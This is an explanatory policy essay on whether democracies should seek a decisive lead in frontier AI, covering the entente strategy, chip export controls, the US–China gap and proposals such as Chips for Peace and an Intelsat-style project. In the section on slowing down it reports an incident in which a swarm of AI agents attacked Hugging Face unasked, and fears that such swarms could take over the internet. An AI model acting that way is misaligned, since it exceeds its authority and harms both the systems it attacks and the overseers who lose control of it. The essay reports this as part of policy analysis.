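# Should democracies lead frontier AI? The entente strategy and its critics

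## Who builds frontier AI and why a lead might be decisive

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are large models that write software, work through mathematics and find flaws in computer networks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Some heads of AI companies and some policy writers want a coalition of democracies to take a lead that rivals cannot match in time, and then offer other states a share of the benefits in return for restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, calls this an "entente strategy". Its critics think it is dangerous or unfair, and some doubt that it could work.

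The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main Chinese competitors are start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and the technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance. Epoch AI, which scores models on a common index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Its data list Google DeepMind under Britain as well, but no other democracy comes close. A model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored about 135, when OpenAI's best had reached about 147 the month before. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

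### Chips and the countries that make them

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for a Washington think tank, explains why it matters. Models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The amount used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five and a half months. Running models after training also takes chips. A model that reasons at length before it answers uses more of them, and so does every extra copy that a company or an army runs.

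Better algorithms, however, halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. Matching last year's frontier models therefore quickly becomes cheaper, while building the next generation becomes more expensive, so a country short of chips will find it easier to follow than to lead. Algorithms and know-how also cross borders easily, but governments can ration chips because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

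The supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through a few allied countries. American firms design most high-end AI chips, and according to Egan, one of them, Nvidia, has about 90 per cent of the market for AI processors in data centres. Nvidia has no chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) names only two major competitors, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them.

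AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and China cannot yet produce it at scale, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Japan, Germany and Britain supply other equipment and materials. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's total value.

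A refusal at any one of these stages can stop a buyer, because even an excellent Chinese chip design is of little use without a factory that can make it. The most capable models are American, but several of the choke points are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so the United States could not block sales at all of them without those governments' help.

Export controls put that refusal into law by limiting sales of chips, chip-making equipment or related services to named countries or firms. The United States began restricting China's access to chip-making equipment in 2019 and to AI chips in 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. But since 2025 it has also promoted large chip sales to chosen partners.

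Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, describes the effects of the early controls. In 2019 Huawei launched an AI chip that TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia's AI chips did not reach until 2020. The American government then cut Huawei off from TSMC. It also blocked the sale of an EUV machine that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had reportedly ordered in April 2018, and SMIC has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years.

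Critics answer that the controls push China to build its own industry faster. Allen partly agrees. After the United States acted against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders made self-reliance a priority, and the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American equipment before any significant control applied to YMTC. But he argues that wanting an industry does not guarantee getting one, and that China advanced rapidly in solar cells and electric cars, where Washington imposed no controls. That comparison shows that China can progress without controls, but it is weaker evidence about whether controls slow progress, since chip-making equipment is far harder to build than a solar panel, as Allen points out.

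The controls also have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips was even easier, because the law covered their sale but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. By late November 2026 the US Commerce Department had tightened the rental rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

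### How far behind China is

The United States has a wide lead in compute, though the estimates measure different things. According to an analysis of company roadmaps that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This comparison covers only two vendors, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves and the American chips that Chinese developers smuggle or rent.

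The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compared the compute that developers can actually use, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that IFP put the leading American developers at about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. Anthropic quotes a study that forecasts a ratio of about 11 to 1 between America and China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. That is lower than IFP's estimate for the present, when the controls still have loopholes, so these ratios are best read as orders of magnitude. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, which is another reason not to rely on its figures alone.

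The American lead in the models themselves is a matter of months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each test task as a question with difficulty δ. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting this formula to thousands of right and wrong answers would be pointless if developers could choose the tasks. The choice mattered a great deal here, since DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its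 set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers cannot easily train for. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives the American model roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

Evidence on the size of America's lead varied during the rest of 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the older estimates no longer held. A week later the British and American testing institutes published a narrower check, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American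 models. In a second test, made up of 41 tasks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

Yet the British institute also saw the distance shrinking. Its results, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relays, put the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, when the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

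By autumn, news reports disagreed about whether the US lead was shrinking or growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a 5 October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent on LiveBench, a general test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap was growing again, perhaps to nine months, and that the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

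Both can be true, because LiveBench and the Artificial Analysis index test different skills and the latter had recently changed its method. Neither score converts directly into months, and a gap measured in months also depends on which models are compared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that models appear in jumps, so matching a Chinese model with the American one just above it gives a different gap from matching it with the one just below.

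Epoch AI dates models by public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for a while, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead. Another Epoch AI figure, four months for 2026, doesn't measure the national gap. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, whatever their country of origin. Leaving DeepSeek's own figures aside, the estimates of the national gap made during 2026 mostly fall between four and nine months. In its paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

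The United States has a large advantage in compute but only a short lead over China. IFP calculated that the advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The evidence for the second number is thin, and several Chinese labs deny that they rely on distillation. Labs can also follow in other ways, such as buying older training data at a discount or picking up research gossip. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates what China could build from its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. If the paper is right, the size of the gap depends partly on how American companies guard and sell their products, and changes in those practices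 could widen or narrow it.

### Why a lead might grow

Some people think a six-month lead could become decisive because they expect AI to speed up AI research. A lab can use a new model to write code and run experiments for the next one before anyone else has it. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and a better model, which can then help develop its successor. Egan and Anthropic both argue that an advantage in compute compounds in this way. Faster research would also make a lead of the same length matter more. If research sped up fourfold, a rival six months behind would lack discoveries that take two years at today's pace.

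Anthropic argues that a state could field a new military capability in weeks, citing its own Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. Whoever has such a system first can repair its own networks or break into others before a follower catches up, which would be a real advantage even if leads never compounded.

The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether this hypothesis is true. The wider gap that Tom's Hardware reported in November is what the hypothesis predicts, but it appeared just after the new rental rules and new defences against distillation, either of which could explain it. The earlier record counts against the hypothesis, since the lag averaged seven months over three years in which compute was very unequal, and on the British cyber tests it was still shrinking in July. Chinese labs also use American models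 in their own research, as Anthropic complains, so they get some of the speed-up for as long as those models are on sale. A company could prevent this by keeping its best system to itself.

### The nuclear bargain

Several writers look to the history of nuclear technology for ideas about what to do with a lead. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The United States still led the field but no longer had a monopoly, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957.

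The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, turned the offer into an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that have the weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. O'Keefe's title deliberately echoes the speech. In his scheme, AI chips play the role that highly enriched uranium plays in the nuclear system, and whoever breaks the rules loses access to the supply.

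He admits that the analogy is loose. Chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and some in the Global South feel that the promised benefits fell short. A more important difference for a plan led by democracies is that the treaty allowed five states to keep their weapons because each had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. The Soviet Union and Communist China qualified on the same terms as the United States, Britain and France.

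AI has no such date, and the proposal that democracies should lead uses a political test instead. A state might claim the right to build the most capable systems because it got there first, because it controls the chips, because its government answers to voters, because it builds more safely than others, or because the rest of the world has agreed to let it. These grounds favour different states. The Netherlands has free elections and the only company that makes EUV chipmaking machines, but no model at the frontier. China has one-party rule and models within months of the frontier. Most of the world's people live in countries that have neither the chips nor the models, and they would still be affected by the results.

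## The case for a decisive lead by a coalition of democracies

People who want democracies to lead start from predictions about what AI will do to power, both between states and within them. Amodei has published the fullest version of the argument, in a series of essays since 2024. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI that outperforms the best human experts will soon be the main source of a country's military and economic power.
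2. It will free rulers from their dependence on soldiers, police and officials, so a dictator who has it might never lose power.
3. A lead in AI may compound, because each generation of systems helps to build the next.
4. Nobody can stop the technology for long, and if democracies hold back, autocracies will build it.
5. It would be far worse for autocracies to hold this power than for democracies to hold it.

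From these he concludes that a coalition of democracies must get there first, with enough of a lead to set terms for everyone else.

Only the last premise is moral, and it also relies on the prediction that democracies would do less harm with the same power. The other premises are empirical claims that could be false, so someone who much prefers democracy to one-party rule can still reject the conclusion.

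### What the premises rest on

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) compares its arrival to the sudden appearance of a country of geniuses. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes how a state could use 100 million such geniuses militarily, assigning 10 million each to planning strategy, making drones, researching weapons and so on. A rival without them, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

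A three-year lead is several times the present American lead over China and longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for. A shorter lead might do as much if AI sped up research enough, but the comparison would then also depend on predicting that speedup. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances are treated as secondary. A better drone design, for example, doesn't help in battle until the drones are built. Amodei partly concedes the point in his definition, where he allows that the physical world may hold these systems back.

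Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt, because a state that has them can threaten to retaliate against any invader. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that this may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

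Autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit on repression. Armed drones could follow every citizen, surveillance systems could list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a personal AI agent could spend years shaping its user's opinions. He fears that repression could then become permanent, because people without comparable AI would have little chance of overthrowing such a state.

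Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where state security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. This is good evidence that a state will use such tools on a huge scale. But the argument depends on AI replacing human police, and in Xinjiang it extends their reach instead.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that repression at home doesn't prove that a government threatens anyone abroad. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. But he argues that any state with a large enough advantage could dominate others, so a repressive one could end up ruling the world as a dictatorship. He adds that a balance of power would not solve the problem, because several equally matched powers could each permanently repress their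 own populations, like the blocs in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

These two dangers need different remedies. A lead helps democracies defend themselves against conquest. It does much less for people living under autocracies, because a government 18 months behind will have the same tools of repression 18 months later. To help them, the coalition would have to deny autocracies those tools indefinitely or use its lead to change how they behave. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. This goal is more ambitious than self-defence, and it is why the strategy includes a bargain as well as a lead.

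Amodei warns that a lead could compound into a "runaway advantage" once AI designs its own successors. By September 2026 he believed this had begun and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. But faster progress across the industry does not necessarily widen the gap between countries.

### Three proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that automated research would soon produce systems far beyond human ability. As an example of a decisive technological lead in war, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition destroyed thousands of Iraqi tanks and lost a few dozen. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development through something like the Manhattan Project.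 He worried most that China could easily steal the labs' algorithms and models.

Aschenbrenner wanted two circles of partners. A small group of close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, would build superintelligence together. A wider group, which could include non-democracies, would agree not to build it. In return, they would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the builders would not use the technology to attack them. He also wanted the lead to give the builders time to work on safety if their systems proved hard to control.

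In "Who will control the future of AI?", published in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries and proposed better security at the labs, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. He also suggested a fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they followed democratic rules for AI. He said little about military superiority, and most of his proposals would also help American AI companies grow.

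Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. Most of the essay describes how AI could improve health, advance science and reduce poverty, but Amodei saw no reason to expect it to favour democracy by itself. He therefore proposed that democracies gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing the AI supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, and would share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. This would isolate the worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition than continuing it.

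Amodei wrote that, at best, this could bring about an "eternal 1991", referring to the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy for a while had no serious rival. He made the name "entente strategy" famous, but took it from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. According to a footnote in his essay, it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark soon replied that racing for such a lead could end in loss of control.

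The three men agreed that the United States should lead and should share some of the benefits. They disagreed about who should build the technology and what outsiders should do in return. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project, while Altman and Amodei expected private companies to do the work in cooperation with governments. Aschenbrenner asked the wider group for restraint but did not require its members to become democracies. Amodei's conditions were more political and included support for spreading democracy.

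### What changed by mid-2026

Amodei then turned his attention to China and chips. After DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that could compete with leading American ones, he wrote an essay, quoted by ChinaTalk, that called export controls even more "existentially important" than before. Anthropic complained that the need for democracies to keep the lead had received too little attention at the Paris AI summit that February.

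In his January 2026 essay, Amodei was more critical of democracies. He listed the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines, and finally AI companies.

Democracies rank so high because the argument about human enforcers applies to them too. Their safeguards against a coup or a police state work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, but AI tools need very few people to run them. Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but can be attacked by. He says they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda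 entirely. He accepts some uses of autonomous weapons but fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

As the head of an AI company, he found it awkward to put AI companies on the list. They lack a state's legitimacy, but they control large data centres and could use their products to manipulate millions of people. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

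In May 2026 Anthropic explained that with its target lead of 12 to 24 months, China would not match the models American labs released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to write the rules. The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. That objection is in tension with Amodei's warning, four months earlier, that an authoritarian country must not be the first to reach self-improving AI. If the contest has no end, democracies would have to keep renewing their lead, and chip controls could not be a brief emergency measure.

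Anthropic also admits that having the best models may not be enough. It lists three other areas of competition: how fast a country adopts AI at home, how widely it sells AI abroad, and whether it stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster and selling them more cheaply.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei gave the coalition six goals. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment while denying them to adversaries, coordinate their rules on dangerous AI, spread its economic benefits, defend one another, reject AI-powered repression, and cooperate on job losses. The coalition would begin with democracies that already agree with one another and gradually admit less similar countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

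The terms for joining the coalition had softened since 2024. Outsiders no longer had to support a campaign to promote democracy, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. An undemocratic government could apparently join if it gave up AI-powered repression and accepted safeguards on the state's use of AI. The proposal kept the military side of the original idea through mutual defence and a plan to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

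### How the strategy would work

The coalition first has to secure the supply chain, so the allied governments that control the choke points would have to adopt rules similar to Washington's. Amodei supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, and wants allied democracies to consider similar measures. But the coalition does not control everything it needs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. China also supplies the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and could restrict them in retaliation.

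Denying chips to adversaries depends on enforcement and timing. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the rental loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The US government has also not been fully committed to denial. NDTV reports that President Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and that Beijing avoided them to develop its own industry.

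The controls can delay China for only a limited number of years, so their value depends on when powerful AI arrives. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy says that hardware will be America's advantage for "the next several years", until China can make the technology for itself. Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive within that period. Denying China chips could work as planned if powerful AI arrives in 2028, but if it takes until the late 2030s, China may well have its own advanced chips by then.

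The coalition then has to turn its advantage in chips into better models and stop rivals from copying them. IFP estimates that even stopping all copying would only bring the United States to the lower end of Anthropic's range. The rest would have to come from tighter chip controls or faster American research. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation without permission is illegal, and it wants American labs to share intelligence about who is doing it.

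The coalition's offer to other countries is only as good as the difference between what it can provide and what they can get elsewhere. Amodei mentions quicker approval of AI-designed medicines and help with cyberdefence, and O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* builds a whole scheme on such exchanges. China can make offers too. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV, and Washington hurried to make a counter-offer. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies win much of the Global South with models that are cheaper and good enough. A country choosing between the two may not care much about a six-month lead, especially if the Chinese system costs less and comes with fewer conditions.

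The strategy then relies on isolation to wear down the states that refuse. This works only if the coalition has enough members to make exclusion a serious loss and the excluded states don't respond aggressively. Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression, and that a lead attracts partners who strengthen it. The same process could run in reverse, since a coalition with a thin lead has less to offer and attracts few partners. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States neared an overwhelming advantage. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy in two years would have a reason to act sooner, and neither Anthropic nor Amodei shows that deterrence would hold during that time.

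Finally, the coalition admits former holdouts on its terms. It would need clear standards and a way to check that new members met them, perhaps inside their security services. The June essay does not explain who would do the checking, or how sovereign members would submit to it. Joining would also require the most from the governments whose behaviour Amodei most wants to change. If he is right that AI can make a dictator's rule permanent, a dictator who joined would be giving up the best protection he could have in exchange for medicines and economic growth. Some might accept, particularly those whose countries are too poor or too small to build such systems themselves, but China is rich and large enough to build its own.

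### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, Amodei also made a demand that seems to conflict with seeking a decisive lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were AI's growing role in AI research and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

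He proposed three measures short of a halt. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, as far as each side could verify them.

On China, Amodei kept most of his earlier position. He warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and urged democracies to keep theirs "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. But he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic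 CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026). This was a change from his 2024 plan, which had offered an adversary a place in the bargain once it gave up competing, because he now needed China's cooperation while it was still a competitor.

The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the agreements he had in mind, from the easiest to the hardest. Governments might ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might agree to test models before release, or set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. The hardest agreement would be to slow or even pause AI development as a whole.

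The comparison suits a contest between equals better than one in which one side intends to stay ahead. The 1991 START treaty, for example, set the same ceilings for the United States and the Soviet Union. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing's first reaction was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS.

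Without an agreement, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Amodei accepts this limit, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. If China kept up its present pace, a six-month lead would allow about six months of extra safety work, well short of the year or two he wants. Once the coalition has used those months this way, they no longer give it a military advantage.

ChinaTalk doubts that China would keep up its pace. Chinese labs learn much from American models, so if American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. Direct limits on American computing or on automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each further gain in ability requires several times more compute, so a lab that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect.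 If this is right, Amodei's slowdown is more practical than it looks. It also weakens one of his premises, because Chinese progress would depend partly on how fast Americans chose to move.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help. Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Washington should keep its export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China. In January he had treated self-improving AI as something democracies had to reach before their rivals. By November he wanted the law to stop American companies from using it at full speed, so stopping China would depend on the chip controls or an agreement with Beijing.

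## The case for an open club that trades benefits for restraint

Amodei's terms of June 2026 would admit some unelected governments, provided they gave up certain uses of AI. Two years earlier, O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, had proposed a more open coalition in *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its democratic allies would start it because they control the chips, but most states willing to follow its rules on AI could join, however they choose their rulers.

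### Three commitments

Members would first regulate frontier AI at home, with narrow rules aimed at catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. The rules would determine whether and how a developer could release a model that had them, and each state could decide for itself how to treat other models. Governments would identify which companies to regulate by tracking who uses the most cloud computing.

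The states that gain most from AI would also have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. O'Keefe suggests options including subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. Recipients would help write the terms from the start. He thinks sharing is a moral duty and that it also serves American interests, since China offers developing countries technology too.

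Finally, members would keep dangerous systems away from non-members. They would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and extend their export controls to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe compares this to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. He wants procedures that stop the most powerful members from acting alone.

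Each commitment would be weak without the others. A state that regulated its own labs might lose business to countries with laxer rules, so members deny those countries chips. If members only denied chips, they would look like rich countries guarding a monopoly, so they offer benefits as compensation. If they shared powerful AI without safety rules, they would spread the danger along with the benefits.

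### Checking and expelling members

O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Members would instead agree on standards and write them into national law. Experts from a central organisation would inspect the results, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would use their spies, police and diplomats to find and correct lapses. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

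In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes the chip controls in more detail. An international agency would certify each country's safety regime, and members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to certified countries. A country that lost its certificate could earn it back. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because the best chips are out of date within months or years. The controls would not affect ordinary electronics, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. He would begin with a registry that gives each chip its own number, then add random audits and, later, hardware that can confirm a chip's location.

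A registry can show where the chips are but not whether a secret military model passed its safety tests. O'Keefe admits that his scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and governments police them in good faith. A government that builds its own systems would have to police itself, and it might be lenient with companies it sees as national champions.

The threat of expulsion is also much more effective against countries that buy chips than against those that make them. The club could hardly expel the United States, whose firms design most of the chips. Allies could put some pressure on Washington, for example if the Netherlands withheld its lithography machines, but they would risk their own access to American technology.

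### Conduct or regime type

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join. He wants the United States to promote democratic uses of AI, but he expects its dangers to affect countries whatever their political system, and he notes that China has shown some openness to preventing a catastrophe. China is trying to make its own advanced chips. If it succeeds, the coalition will lose much of its power to exclude, and he thinks the scheme would be "seriously weakened" unless China were a member. That is a reason to offer China membership early, while it still has something to gain from joining.

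Judging states by their conduct does less to address Amodei's other fear, permanent dictatorship. A one-party state could meet every safety standard in *Chips for Peace* and still use AI to watch its citizens, because the standards cover only catastrophic risks. The club could also ban AI-powered repression, as Amodei proposes. But then it would be asking autocrats to change how they rule, and its conduct test would come close to a test of regime type. The open club should therefore appeal more to people who mainly fear accidents and weapons than to those who mainly fear tyranny.

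Other proposals also base access on conduct but set different conditions. MIRI, a research institute that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, proposes an agreement to halt its development. The United States and China would both be founders, and any state that accepts the halt could join. Members could use supervised computing clusters for harmless purposes. Outsiders would lose access to chips, and a state that kept building superintelligence would face sanctions and eventually sabotage.

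*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes tying access to verifiable compliance and building the checks into the chips. Regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would certify compliance so that rich countries were not the only judges, since whoever judges "good conduct" can define it to suit themselves. Belfield expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips but had no effective frontier AI rules when he wrote.

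### What Intelsat did

The open club has a precedent in satellite communications. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, examines Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

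In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement to own and run the network together. The US government kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly for speed and partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The agreement instead allocated votes by each country's estimated use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Newcomers could together hold at most 17 per cent, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

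The allies still had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European votes. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it.

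The Europeans also got a promise of new negotiations once the system was running. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, whatever its form of government. The agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 but stayed small.

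Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept less power later in return for speed and control at the start. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. AGI would also matter far more to armies than communications satellites did. On the other hand, the United States needs its allies more this time, because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain.

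Intelsat is less encouraging about restraint. The interim agreement banned separate regional systems, but the permanent one allowed them under certain procedures, and regional competitors appeared in the 1980s. Members accepted the ban when few of them could have built a rival network anyway.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative sketch, adapts the model to AI. Nine democracies would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could then buy shares and join if they accepted the rules. Taiwan could join only later, because making it a founder might deter China.

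Countries that did not join could still earn benefits by their conduct. To be "in good standing", a country would have to show that it had not tried to train a model using more than 10^27 computing operations without permission. It would also have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population, and could pay to use its models. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

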